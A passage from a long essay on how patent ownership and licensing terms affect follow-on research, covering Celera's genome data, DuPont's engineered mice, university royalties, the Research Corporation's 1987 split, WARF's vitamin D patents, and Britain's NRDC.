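| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | −0.88 | −0.33 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | −16.2 points | −15.8 points |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | −2.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |

The unadjusted comparison is biased against Celera because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance and left the less promising ones. Adjusting for earlier papers cuts the gap in publications by more than half but hardly changes the gap in tentative links.

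Earlier papers may be a poor guide to a gene's promise, so Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers did not predict which genes came first. Research on each group increased in the year of its release. The 2003 group soon attracted as many new papers a year as the 2002 group, but it remained behind in links to traits and diseases. The data are consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

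Williams puts the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 per cent. Her individual estimates vary more, depending on the method. For publications alone, they range from about 12 to 66 per cent of the average. Some scientists may have switched to other genes, in which case total research fell by less.

Engineered mice provide a test of what happens when a patent owner relaxes its terms. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of mice used in genetics: Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can alter genes in particular organs, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, researchers had to obtain costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. In the late 1990s, DuPont made two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research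 agency. Academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee for the mouse. DuPont also gave up its "reach-through" rights, or claims on later discoveries made with the mice.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2008), Murray, Aghion and colleagues collected more than 2,000 papers that each introduced an engineered mouse. The agreements affected about a tenth of them. They compared the change in citations to the affected papers with the change for papers on other mice over the same years. According to Williams's summary of their draft, citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40 per cent. Most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before, and the new citing papers had more varied keywords and appeared in a wider range of journals.

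Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain before the agreement, which produced a significant increase in their citations from basic research journals. Onco mice had already been available, but researchers had needed separate licences as their work moved towards applications. For these mice, citations from applied journals rose too.

The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found no reduction in the creation of new engineered mice when access became cheaper, although the prospect of less control over new mice might have discouraged people from making them. This is reassuring about academics, who presumably made mice mainly for their own research and publications, but it is weaker evidence about how a company would decide whether to invest in a drug.

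Gene patents, by contrast, had on average no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation, according to *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019). The study matched the gene sequences claimed in American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with other genes would have made the effect of patents look more favorable than it was. Sampat and Williams instead compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck.

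### Why a contract did more damage than a patent

These results may reflect what a researcher had to do before starting work. A patent application describes the gene, so anyone can read the sequence and begin. The researcher may be infringing but might not know it, and an owner has little to gain from suing a university laboratory. Celera's users, by contrast, had to accept its conditions before they could see the data.

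The contract formally allowed academic research, but it made academics nervous. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A biologist wanting to turn a finding into a diagnostic test would have had to negotiate with a company that was developing genetic tests itself.

Controlling a physical object has a similar effect. A laboratory can ignore a patent on a mouse more easily than it can work without the mouse. Williams cites surveys of biomedical researchers suggesting that limits on access to research inputs such as data and software change which projects they choose. DuPont's restrictions involved both kinds of control. Its patents gave it the power to set conditions, while the practical obstacles were the licence terms and the supply of mice. The agreements with the NIH lifted the restrictions but left the patents in place.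 The owner of the patent on "knock-out" mice, which are made with another technique for altering genes, never enforced it against academic follow-on research.

There are two reasons to think patents may still hinder some research. First, Celera was also applying for patents on its genes. Most of these applications failed, but scientists could not have known in 2001 that they would, so fear of a future patent might explain some of the damage that Williams attributes to the contract. Second, a few patents could be harmful even if the average effect is near zero. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer, and opponents of gene patents challenged them in a case that reached the US Supreme Court.

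### When researchers share in the proceeds

A scientist who expects royalties has a personal reason to care about patents. According to figures cited in the 2008 draft by Murray and colleagues, nearly a quarter of elite academic life scientists held at least one patent, mostly on discoveries from their university research.

Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction of (Public) Research Output*, followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that scientists published more papers after patenting, although critics worry that they publish less. The increase remained after allowing for productive scientists being more likely to patent, and the quality of the papers did not fall. But their research may have shifted towards questions of commercial interest. In the earlier formula, a positive return r likewise changed the ranking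 of projects without making anyone less diligent or careful.

Royalties can also affect how hard researchers try to commercialise their work. The share of licensing income that inventors receive varies among American universities. *Incentives and Invention in Universities* (Lach and Schankerman, 2008) found that universities offering larger shares earned more from licences, after adjusting for differences in size, quality and research funding. The effect was stronger at private universities. Scientists responded to royalties paid to their laboratories as well as to those paid to them personally, so even a scientist with no interest in personal wealth may prefer a patentable project.

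Norway made a much larger change in 2003, when it ended the "professor's privilege" that had let professors own their inventions outright. The government transferred ownership to the universities and left researchers with about a third of the income. *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) found that the rates at which university researchers started companies and filed patents each fell by about half, and that measures of the quality of both also declined. Transferring title to an institution may therefore reduce the influence of financial incentives on researchers, but it can also leave inventions unused. However, professors who gave up on start-ups might have done more useful research instead.

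The source of funding can also matter. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina and colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced some of the loss. The researchers published fewer papers and founded fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be more basic and of higher quality, while the extra patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to private companies. Federal cuts reduce total funding as well as changing who owns the results, but a shortage of money alone is unlikely to explain the rise in patents. Companies that pay for university research often negotiate for rights to the results, whereas the federal government generally lets the university keep them.

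### What exclusivity pays for

Patent ownership can obstruct researchers who want to study an invention, but it can also help bring one to market. Suppose the coating needs $30 million of field trials before regulators will approve it. If every manufacturer could sell it afterwards, competition would push the price towards the cost of production, and the company that paid for the trials would never recover its money. Each manufacturer would therefore prefer to let another go first. An exclusive licence gives one of them a reason to pay, and growers get a coating that might otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. The cancer trials in the previous section suggest that companies invest less when they expect a shorter period of protected sales.

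The argument is weaker for early research. Murray and colleagues use a model in which a company can order its scientists to take the most practical route, while academics choose for themselves. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a finished product is worth 100 and is two steps away. Each step has a one-in-two chance of success, but only if the scientist takes the practical route, which half of scientists prefer. An academic costs 2. A company's scientist costs 17, because the company must pay extra for the risk of being assigned work the scientist dislikes.

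At the last step, the company expects 50 minus 17, or 33. The academic has only a one-in-four chance of success and expects 25 minus 2, or 23, so the company should do the work. One step earlier, success is worth only 33, the value of reaching the last step. The company would expect 16.5 minus 17 and lose money, while the academic would expect 8.25 minus 2, or 6.25. The same project should therefore begin with academic freedom and end under company control. The case for academics is stronger if their detours sometimes open new lines of research, as the work on the more accessible mice did.

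Even Celera may have done more good than harm. The Human Genome Project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If Celera entered the race because it expected to sell its data, and the competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, the benefit could outweigh the lost research on 6 per cent of the genes. Williams says explicitly that her estimates do not settle this. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release the data might have preserved the incentive without the restrictions, though the two sides would have had to agree on a price.

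In *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, Williams (2017) identifies three things we need to know: whether disclosing inventions in patents changes research, how much investment in new technologies rises when patents are stronger, and how existing patents affect follow-on research. The gene and mouse studies mainly concern follow-on research. Finding that patents rarely block it would not show that the patents were needed to produce the inventions.

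Ownership itself causes some problems. Somebody has to keep the result confidential until the office files the patent application, and the hope of income can draw researchers towards patentable subjects even if they license the results generously. But most of the measured harm to follow-on research came from restrictions that the owner could have dropped while keeping the patent. The Orchard Fund could give one manufacturer the exclusive right to sell the coating for apples, let any laboratory experiment with it free of charge, and offer the pear rights on published terms so that nobody had to fear hold-up. These terms would reduce the fund's bargaining power, so a fund that relies on royalties might not offer them voluntarily. DuPont relaxed its terms for academics only when it reached an agreement with the NIH, which funded much of their research.

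## The Research Corporation and its 1987 split

From 1912 to 1987, the Research Corporation worked much like the Orchard Fund. It held patents, collected royalties and spent its income on grants to scientists. In 1987 it moved the patents into a separate organisation. Its reports, proposals and memos cover both the patents and the grants, so they offer some evidence of how far the patents influenced the grants and why the foundation gave the patents up.

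### A charity built on a patent

Frederick Gardner Cottrell, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the electrostatic precipitator, which uses an electric charge to pull particles out of factory smoke. It reduced pollution and recovered valuable metals that had been lost up the chimney. Cottrell wanted the profits to pay for other scientists' research, according to *Our History*, the Research Corporation's own account. The foundation is now called Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA).

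Neither Cottrell's university nor the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body in Washington, took on the patents, probably in part because of a general wariness of patents. Sampat (2003) argues that most American universities stayed out of patenting for much of the 20th century because they feared compromising the public side of academic research. An institution that owned Cottrell's patents would have had to find customers and sue infringers. The Smithsonian's regents did back the plan, and its secretary, Charles Walcott, helped recruit a board of scientists and served as the new charity's unpaid executive officer. The Research Corporation began in 1912 with the rights to the precipitator as its only endowment. This kept the patents out of the university, but the organisation that owned them also made the grants.

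The precipitator business earned enough for a first grant in 1918. Later grants supported Robert Goddard's work on rockets and Ernest Lawrence's invention of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In 1954 the foundation spun off the business. It sold most of its interest and invested the proceeds, and by 1983 it no longer owned any of the business.

Other inventors had also donated patents or royalties, and the foundation often spent the income on research related to the original invention. Royalties from synthetic vitamin B1 paid for a nutrition programme. Income from an antifungal antibiotic went to biomedical research and later to medical mycology, the study of disease-causing fungi. A method of producing hybrid seed corn funded work on the genetics of food crops, and a patent on the maser and laser funded physics. According to Research Corporation's *Report for 1981*, the vitamin programme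 made 26 grants in 1967, worth just over $500,000. The foundation's 97 general grants in the natural sciences that year totalled $407,991.

The foundation later closed all four programmes as the donated patents expired and its investments did badly. So patent income influenced which subjects it funded, but not in the way the earlier formula describes. The foundation was spending royalties already earned from the vitamin on a related subject, nutrition, rather than choosing that subject in the hope of new royalties. That could still distort priorities, because the importance of studying nutrition does not depend on when a vitamin patent expires.

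### Managing other people's inventions

Running the precipitator patents had taught the staff how to license inventions, and in 1937 the foundation agreed to manage all the scientific patents of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1981 the foundation had agreements with 284 institutions. A university could send it an invention, and the staff would judge whether it worked, whether they could patent it and whether anyone would buy it. If they accepted the invention, the foundation took title, paid for the patent application, looked for companies to license it and divided the royalties.

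Michigan State University signed one of these agreements in 1950. According to LibreTexts' *Profits from Cisplatin*, a chapter in an online chemistry textbook, the inventors received the first 15 per cent of royalties, and the university and the foundation each received 42.5 per cent. The foundation had to cover its costs from its share, including those for inventions that never earned anything.

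Michigan State later produced one of the foundation's most valuable inventions. Barnett Rosenberg and his colleagues discovered that certain platinum compounds stopped cells from dividing and could treat cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved their drug, cisplatin, in 1978. *Patent Policy Battle Rages in Congress*, an article Research Corporation wrote shortly before the approval, reported that the foundation had licensed the drug through its invention programme and that Bristol Laboratories would sell it.

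The foundation's gross royalties rose from $1.28 million in 1978 to $6.58 million in 1981. Most of the 1981 increase came from an anticancer drug, presumably cisplatin, and a burn ointment. The *Report for 1981* compares the foundation's position that year with its position in 1967.

| | 1967 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with agreements | 195 | 284 |
| Inventions submitted | 366 | 355 |
| Inventions accepted | 45 | 30 |
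| Gross royalties | $1.19 million | $6.58 million |
| Royalties the foundation kept | $1.05 million | $2.10 million |
| Cost of the patent programme | Under $0.5 million | Over $2 million |
| Grants paid | About $2.3 million | $2.5 million |

Between 1967 and 1981, gross royalties grew more than fivefold, but the amount the foundation kept only doubled. In 1967 most of the money came from donated inventions, and the foundation kept 89 cents of every dollar. By 1981 all of it came from inventions that the foundation managed for others, and it kept 32 cents. Its costs more than quadrupled over the same period, so the surplus available for grants fell from over $550,000 to roughly nothing.

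### How separate were the grants?

In its 1981 report, the foundation called its grants programme and its invention programme "separate and independent" activities. The foundation did largely keep its choice of grant applicants separate from the invention programme. At least five outside referees reviewed each proposal, and a committee of mostly active scientists from outside the foundation then decided by majority vote. The foundation's staff did not alter the committee's recommendations. The outside members served five years without pay and agreed not to apply for grants during that time.

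The grants also went largely to subjects unlikely to produce inventions for the patent programme. In 1981 nearly two-thirds of new grant money went to the physical sciences. Of the 30 inventions the foundation accepted that year, 26 were diagnostic tests, drugs, genetic engineering and related cell methods, or a biomedical device. A committee trying to maximise royalties would have chosen very different projects. A grant could earn the foundation royalties only if it led to an invention, the university submitted that invention, the patent staff accepted it and a company licensed it.

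The separation was weaker at the top. James Coles, the president, sat on both the grants committee and the board's patent committee. In 1979 a board committee reviewed the foundation's goals, and its report covered both royalty forecasts and how balancing the budget would affect existing programmes. This seems unavoidable, since a board responsible for both activities has to know whether it can afford them, but it meant the directors had reason to care about royalties when they set the grants budget.

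Research Corporation's *Complete Patent Management*, a proposal filed with a draft letter of June 1983, would have connected the two programmes directly. The foundation would become a university's exclusive licensing agent for five years and pay all the costs. A representative on campus would monitor research for inventions, and the foundation would help find money for projects with commercial potential. The university could veto any patent application it thought was against the public interest. It would receive about 60 per cent of gross royalties and the foundation about 40 per cent.

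Once the foundation had covered its costs, it would spend up to half of its share on a special grant programme for that university, run by the foundation's grants division. Out of every $100 in royalties, the university would receive $60 and the foundation $40, of which up to $20 would go to the grants.

The proposal did not require these grants to support patentable work, and the grants division might have used its usual referees. But scientists elsewhere could not have applied. A physicist at a university with a lucrative drug would have had a better chance of a grant than an equally good physicist at a university that licensed its own inventions. The grants would also have helped the patent staff win customers, giving the foundation a reason to offer them that was unrelated to the research. Separating the committee from the patent staff would not have prevented this, because the patent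 agreement would already have determined who could apply. As a proposal, the document is better evidence of what the managers thought acceptable than of what the foundation did.

### Losing money and losing customers

In every year from 1977 to 1980, the Research Corporation spent more on its patent programme than it kept from royalties. Mowery and Sampat (2001), in *Patenting and Licensing University Inventions*, trace the start of the foundation's decline as a patent manager to its growing deficits in the 1970s. Lower investment returns and the foundation's wish to keep making grants also contributed to the deficits. Between 1968 and 1981, the foundation spent $19.6 million of its capital on grants and operating expenses. It was still far from insolvent, with total assets of $46.3 million at the start of the 1982 financial year.

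Some universities were also dissatisfied with the service. George Stadler was working in a university research office when he wrote to the head of invention administration at the foundation, which he later joined. Stadler (1976), in *Letter from George M. Stadler to Willard Marcy*, argued that neither a campus patent office nor an outside body such as the Research Corporation was an adequate solution.

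In its 1981 report, the foundation welcomed the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 for helping to bring inventions into public use. But the Act let universities own federally funded inventions, which gave them a reason to build their own licensing offices. Mowery and Sampat count it among the causes of the foundation's withdrawal. Under the older agreements, a university could decide case by case which inventions to submit, so one with its own licensing office could keep the most promising and send the foundation the rest. An exclusive five-year agreement would have prevented that, which may explain why the foundation offered so much in return.

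### Fees, royalties and tax

American charities generally pay no income tax, but they can owe tax on profits from a regular business unrelated to their charitable purpose. Royalties are exempt from this tax. Payments for services have no such exemption, so a charity that manages patents needs to know which it is receiving.

In *Rev. Rul. 73-193* (1973), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a charity that made research grants and managed inventions for universities. The charity took title to the inventions, licensed them, kept an agreed portion of the royalties and passed on the rest. If an agreement ended, the inventions went back to the university. The IRS decided that the charity held "bare legal title" on behalf of the universities and inventors, who were the real owners. The portion it kept was therefore a fee for its services and did not qualify for the royalty exemption.

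The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-297* (1976) reached the opposite result for a body that supported research at a single university. Its inventors permanently gave up all their rights in exchange for a percentage of future royalties. Because the body actually owned the patents, its licensing income counted as royalties and was exempt.

Suppose two bodies each collect $100 from a manufacturer, pass on $60 and spend $30 on patent work. If one holds title for others, its $10 profit may be taxable. If the other owns its patents outright, it has no taxable income from the licence, even though it may have done exactly the same work. The tax rules therefore favoured full ownership, which gives a funder more control over inventions and could make it harder to separate the funder from them.

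Neither ruling names the organisation. The first description resembles the Research Corporation but might fit another charity, and the second clearly does not fit a foundation with hundreds of clients. The distinction still mattered to the Research Corporation, because after 1977 it no longer received royalties from donated inventions. By the end of 1981 it had signed "modernized" agreements with 124 institutions. These appear to have given it beneficial ownership, meaning the right to benefit from an invention as well as to hold its title. Beneficial ownership had secured the exemption in the 1976 ruling. The foundation did not say in its report whether tax was the reason for the change.

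The tax question became more important as the patent business recovered. While the programme was losing money, it had no profit to tax. But in a February 1983 memo, Stadler, by then the foundation's vice-president for patents and licensing, expected annual royalties to reach $10 million that year. The foundation's usual 40 per cent would have been $4 million, about twice what the programme had cost in 1981.

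### What Congress allowed

A draft of the U.S. Senate's *A Bill To amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1954*, prepared for Senator Slade Gorton in 1986, would have given charitable status to a class of patent-management organisations. To qualify, an organisation had to work exclusively on managing technology for research institutions, returning the income to them after expenses and making research grants to them. One or more tax-exempt organisations had to control it. By passing the bill, Congress would have endorsed the combination of grant-making and patent management that the Research Corporation was about to end.

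The law that passed was much narrower. Section 1605 of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, reproduced in Code Publishing's notes to the tax code, gave this status only to an organisation incorporated on July 20, 1981, that earned at least 80 per cent of its revenue from institutions in its own state. The likely beneficiary was the Washington Research Foundation, in Gorton's home state, which University of Washington Magazine's *Washington Research Foundation* (2021) dates to about 1981. The Research Corporation did not qualify because it was founded nearly 70 years earlier.

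Another part of the same section closely fits the Research Corporation, although it names no organisation. It covered a private foundation incorporated before 1913 whose main purposes were supporting research and providing technology transfer services. Such a foundation could move all its patents, copyrights and know-how, along with up to $35 million in investments, receivables and cash, to a new technology transfer organisation "in exchange for debt". It would not incur several taxes that private foundations otherwise face on improper investments and dealings as a result of the transfer.

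The new organisation could have no private shareholders. It could distribute its net earnings only to research organisations or private foundations, and if it closed, its remaining assets could go only to research organisations. These conditions kept private investors out but let the patent body send profits to the foundation.

### Research Corporation Technologies

In 1987 the foundation used the new law to create Research Corporation Technologies (RCT), which took over the foundation's rights to patents and licences. According to LibreTexts, the foundation judged that a charity could not carry out the investing and business activities that technology transfer required. RCT was a nonprofit company without shareholders, but it paid taxes and made no grants. It spent its revenue on licensing, patent lawsuits and starting companies to commercialise inventions.

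The foundation had been planning such activities for several years. The February 1983 memo proposed a commercial subsidiary that would sell partnerships in university research to private investors. Most of the subsidiary's profits would support projects that were "too risky" for those investors but had commercial potential. The grants programme paid for fundamental research whether or not it could make money. In 1984 the stockbroker E. F. Hutton agreed to try to raise $25 million for a university technology fund associated with the foundation. If these plans had succeeded inside the charity, a growing share of its research money could have gone to commercial projects. Moving them to RCT avoided that, intentionally or not.

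The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes RCT as "a wholly independent company". But the 1986 Act provided for the foundation to receive debt in exchange for its assets, which would make it a creditor of RCT, which now held the patents. How much this matters depends on the interest rate and repayment schedule, which the Act did not specify. A loan of $35 million at 6 per cent, for example, would pay the foundation $2.1 million a year, the same as its share of royalties in 1981. Like the fixed payment promised to the Orchard Fund, this would give the foundation a stake in the patents only if RCT relied on a few of them to pay it.

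### The dispute over cisplatin

Michigan State's 1950 agreement passed to RCT along with the patents. By the late 1990s the university had earned more than $160 million from cisplatin and a related drug, carboplatin, which the FDA approved in 1989. The two drugs supplied nearly all the university's royalty income and almost 20 per cent of RCT's revenue.

In 1995 Michigan State sued to end the agreement. It accused RCT of "unconscionably" enriching itself by paying bonuses to senior officials instead of supporting university research. It demanded $50 million in damages from RCT and another $50 million from the Research Corporation, even though the foundation had transferred its patents eight years earlier.

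The university also said that it no longer needed RCT. Finn's *Michigan State University Patent Dispute Illustrates Changes In Technology Transfer* reported that Frederic Erbisch of Michigan State believed the university could handle its patents without outside help. The university also had a large financial incentive to end the agreement, because its share of the royalties left after the inventors were paid would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Out of every $100 in royalties, it would get $59.50, a gain of $17, and RCT would get $25.50.

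Rosenberg sided against his former employer and complained about "selfish, money-hungry university personnel". An official at another university with a similar contract thought that Michigan State should keep to the terms it had signed. It was reasonable to suspect that the university wanted more money, but it could still be right about RCT. Before the split, the foundation could spend whatever remained of its royalty share after expenses on grants. Afterwards, RCT spent its share on the patent business. The Act barred RCT from distributing its net earnings to individuals but set no specific limit on salaries. Michigan State was objecting to a real drawback of separation. The patents had contributed little or nothing to grants between 1977 and 1981, but with royalties rising they might have contributed much more later.

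The two sides settled by early 1999 without publishing the full terms. RCT continued to manage both drugs, so Michigan State did not regain control of the patents. The university received a larger share of the royalties from carboplatin, which was by then earning nearly six times as much as cisplatin. RCT agreed to pay the university another $4.5 million over two years. RCT remained responsible for defending a newer cisplatin patent against four makers of generic drugs, who argued that it covered essentially the same invention as the original.

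Rosenberg used his share to leave the university in 1988 and set up a cancer research institute. He later told The State News (2004), Michigan State's student newspaper, that the institute was losing its royalty income. He hoped to patent another cancer drug already in clinical trials. His approach was a smaller version of Cottrell's plan, in which one successful invention paid for the search for the next.

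### Was the research agenda a reason?

Little evidence suggests that the foundation separated its patents to protect its choice of research. Its stated concern was what business activities a charity could carry on. Mowery and Sampat point to deficits, federal policy towards philanthropic organisations and the Bayh-Dole Act. The 1983 and 1984 proposals aimed to expand technology transfer and make it more profitable, and the managers behind them seemed comfortable using the proceeds to fund commercially promising work. The 1981 report already described the grants as independent, so the foundation may not have thought it had a problem. Concern for the integrity of research is more evident in the universities' earlier reluctance to own patents at all.

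The foundation's grants do not seem to have changed much after the split. It still funds basic research in the physical sciences, mainly astronomy, chemistry and physics, and claims no rights to the resulting discoveries. If royalties had led it to favour patentable work, we might expect a clearer shift after they stopped. But this is a weak test, because outside scientists had already been choosing the projects. A foundation whose own staff chose the grants might have changed much more after giving up its patents.

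## Separate patent bodies in Wisconsin and Britain

The Research Corporation made grants and owned patents for 75 years before it separated these activities. Two other patent holders were legally separate from the researchers' institutions from the start. Alumni of the University of Wisconsin founded the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) in 1925 to license the university's inventions and pay for more of its research. The British Parliament created the National Research Development Corporation (NRDC) in 1948 to license inventions from government laboratories and universities across the country.

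### Why Wisconsin set up a foundation

In 1924 Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, found that ultraviolet light could make certain fats able to prevent rickets, a disease that deforms children's bones. The light was creating vitamin D. According to *Patenting University Research* (Apple, 1989), Steenbock asked a journal to delay his paper while he sought a patent. He released it that August, after a former colleague warned him by telegram that someone else was doing similar work.

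Steenbock wanted a patent partly because of what had happened when his colleague Stephen Babcock refused to patent his test for the butterfat in milk. Manufacturers sold badly made copies until states began checking the equipment. Vitamin D soon led to worse abuses, such as a Chicago drugstore selling "Bottled Sunshine", supposedly irradiated olive oil, for $1.25. Steenbock thought a patent would let him control quality and advertising, and that the royalties could pay for research. He also wanted to keep the process away from makers of margarine, which competed with Wisconsin's butter.

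Several colleagues objected that discoveries made with public money belonged to the public. F. B. Morrison, a professor of animal husbandry, worried that patents would draw researchers towards commercially promising projects and away from pure research.

Steenbock offered his patent rights to the university, but its regents were reluctant to put public money into a speculative venture unless he guaranteed to repay it. He had already lost the chance to patent a vitamin A process while they delayed. He turned to a plan, proposed in 1921 by a chemist and a patent lawyer in Chicago, for friends of a university to run an independent corporation that managed its patents. The dean of the graduate school recruited some alumni, and they set up WARF.

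### From licences to grants

Quaker Oats signed a contract in 1927 that gave it exclusive use of the irradiation process for its products until 1940. It paid $5,000 a year at first, and the fee rose in stages to $60,000 once it had irradiated products on sale. Five drug companies received licences in 1929. By the end of 1939, licences had brought in $7,478,558, of which Steenbock had received or been allotted $760,000, according to Denman's federal appeals court opinion in *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (1944).

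Steenbock did not want any of the income, because he thought payment would compromise him as a scientist. WARF's trustees insisted that he take 15 per cent of the net income, since other inventors might otherwise refuse to hand over their patents. They invested the remaining 85 per cent and funded research only from the returns. They broke this rule once, during the Depression, when they used capital to pay 29 professors whom the university might otherwise have had to lay off.

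WARF gave its grants to the university's Research Committee, which chose the projects. The first grant, in 1928–29, was $1,200 for a single project. Five years later the annual total was $147,663. The university badly needed the money because it had banned gifts from foundations between 1925 and 1930.

Investing the royalties also weakened the link between any one patent and the research budget. Suppose a body like WARF had owned the Orchard Fund's coating. Out of $10 million in royalties, $1.5 million would go to the inventors and $8.5 million would be invested. At a return of 4 per cent, the investment would provide $340,000 a year for research indefinitely. The university would still gain from the coating, but a committee could not fix a shortfall in next year's budget by picking patentable projects this year.

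The link weakened as the investments grew. Apple reports that by 1986 patents had brought in more than $30 million but accounted for only 20 per cent of WARF's income. She says the Steenbock patents earned $20 million, while figures from Walters (2015), WARF's historian, imply about $14 million. Either sum is less than 1 per cent of WARF's 2015 endowment of $2.6 billion.

In the year to June 2026, WARF provided $160.7 million in support, including $39.6 million in its own services. The university's vice chancellor for research identifies the priorities, and WARF's board decides how much to spend on them (WARF, 2026). Up to 13 faculty committees then decide who gets the money, according to WARF's *Determining and Distributing Funds to Support UW-Madison*. Their fields include the humanities, which produce very few patents.

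However, WARF also supports research through two programmes of its own, WARF Accelerator and WARF Therapeutics, which develop inventions and drug candidates with commercial potential. The board can also favour some of the university's priorities over others. In 2026 it approved an extra $27 million for fusion energy, quantum technology, national security and brain health. The vice chancellor had requested the money, and the topics matched federal agencies' priorities, so the hope of federal grants probably influenced the choice more than the hope of royalties.

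### Margarine and the courts

Steenbock gave WARF his patents on the condition that it not license the process for margarine without the consent of the university's president. The Orchard Fund could use a similar condition to protect small growers, but Steenbock's protected butter producers and let the university control an important licence it did not legally own.

Licensing the patent for margarine would have increased royalties, so greed for royalties cannot explain the refusal to do so. Steenbock was worried about the dairy industry and about "the possible reaction of the dairy interests to research at the University". The state legislature paid for much of the university and was so hostile to margarine that in 1925 it asked Congress to ban its manufacture and sale. The university's financial interest in the patent was in protecting its state funding.

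Morrison, who generally opposed patents, defended the refusal by saying that people did not need margarine to get vitamin D. In 1925 the main alternative was cod-liver oil, which children hated. WARF later told the appeals court that people at the university had feared margarine makers would falsely claim their product was as good as butter. The judges were unimpressed, because WARF already supervised its licensees' advertising and had offered no reason to think that margarine makers were more dishonest than cereal companies.

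The case had begun when WARF sued Vitamin Technologists for using ultraviolet lamps without a licence. WARF won in the district court but lost on appeal in 1944. Apple explains that the judges held that Steenbock had discovered a natural process, which nobody could patent. Denman added, when refusing WARF a rehearing in *Vitamin Technologists, Inc. v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation*, that the margarine policy was against the public interest. Rickets was a disease of the poor, and margarine was the "butter of the poor". WARF had allowed the irradiation of margarine only under wartime pressure from the federal government. The court held that the margarine policy would have justified denying WARF an injunction even if the patents had been valid.

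The harm to children is hard to estimate because other sources of vitamin D became cheaper and more pleasant during the 1930s. By 1942 Steenbock himself accepted that WARF could no longer protect butter by withholding a licence.

Time's *Storm over Sunshine D* reported that the Justice Department also accused WARF of conspiring with 16 companies to suppress competition. WARF replied that nobody could monopolise a vitamin that people get from sunshine and oily fish. After the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 1945, WARF filed new lawsuits elsewhere. The two sides settled in 1946, and WARF admitted no wrongdoing but gave up its remaining vitamin D patents to the public. According to WARF's *Agreeing to Disagree*, the patents technically remained valid, while Apple says the courts had invalidated them. The outcome made little practical difference, because the main patent had expired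 in August 1945 and WARF had already invested the royalties.

### The tax dispute

By the 1950s WARF also ran a testing laboratory and looked after land in the Wisconsin Dells, a tourist area. It paid tax on these activities but not on its patents and investments. In November 1962 the Milwaukee office of the IRS threatened to remove WARF's tax exemption entirely. It argued that licensing inventions was a competitive business and that WARF was a "feeder corporation", a business whose profits go to a good cause.

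According to WARF's own history, the trustees began moving the taxable businesses into subsidiaries that year. WARF's lawyers also produced evidence of how closely it worked with the university. In 1967 the IRS's national office upheld the exemption because WARF existed mainly for the university's benefit. Moving the businesses into subsidiaries had helped save the exemption, but so had WARF's close ties to the university. A patent owner that stayed separate from the researchers and sent its profits to unrelated causes could not have cited such ties.

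### Britain's answer to penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, and British scientists with support from the government's Medical Research Council (MRC) worked out how to purify it during the Second World War. Spinardi, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, calls penicillin perhaps the most infamous case of Britain failing to patent an invention that earned money for other countries. Parliament created the National Research Development Corporation (NRDC) to prevent this from happening again.

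A minister appointed the NRDC's members, and the government lent it money and expected it to repay the loans in the long run. The NRDC had first refusal on inventions from publicly funded research. *Financing Industrial Development in the United Kingdom*, a paper by Grossfield, a member of its staff, explains that rights to inventions from government laboratories generally passed to it automatically. Universities transferred theirs by agreement and received part of the revenue. The NRDC paid for patents, looked for licensees, preferably British ones, and sometimes financed development, most famously of the hovercraft. It had no laboratories of its own. Researchers who wanted a patent had to approach it as early as possible before publishing.

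Its income, like that of American universities, depended on a few successes. By March 1966 it had accepted more than 3,700 inventions and earned about £2.76 million in royalties. Two inventions licensed in the United States had supplied over a third of its licensing income.

The antibiotic cephalosporin later earned far more. According to Bodleian Libraries' *National Research Development Corporation (NRDC)*, a guide to the papers of the Oxford scientist Edward Abraham, royalties came to £152 million, which the NRDC shared with the inventors. The university's share of an invention's revenue depended on its agreement with the NRDC, and an inventor's share depended on their terms of employment.

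From 1949 the NRDC helped to coordinate this research at Oxford and at Clevedon, near Bristol. It persuaded the drug company Glaxo to join, paid for work on large-scale production, and in 1958 hired Abraham as a consultant. The NRDC could clearly work with scientists when it recognised a product.

### The antibody nobody patented

In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler, at the MRC's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, found a way to make monoclonal antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise foreign substances. Milstein and Köhler fused antibody-producing mouse cells with cancer cells, and the resulting hybrids could keep producing a single kind of antibody.

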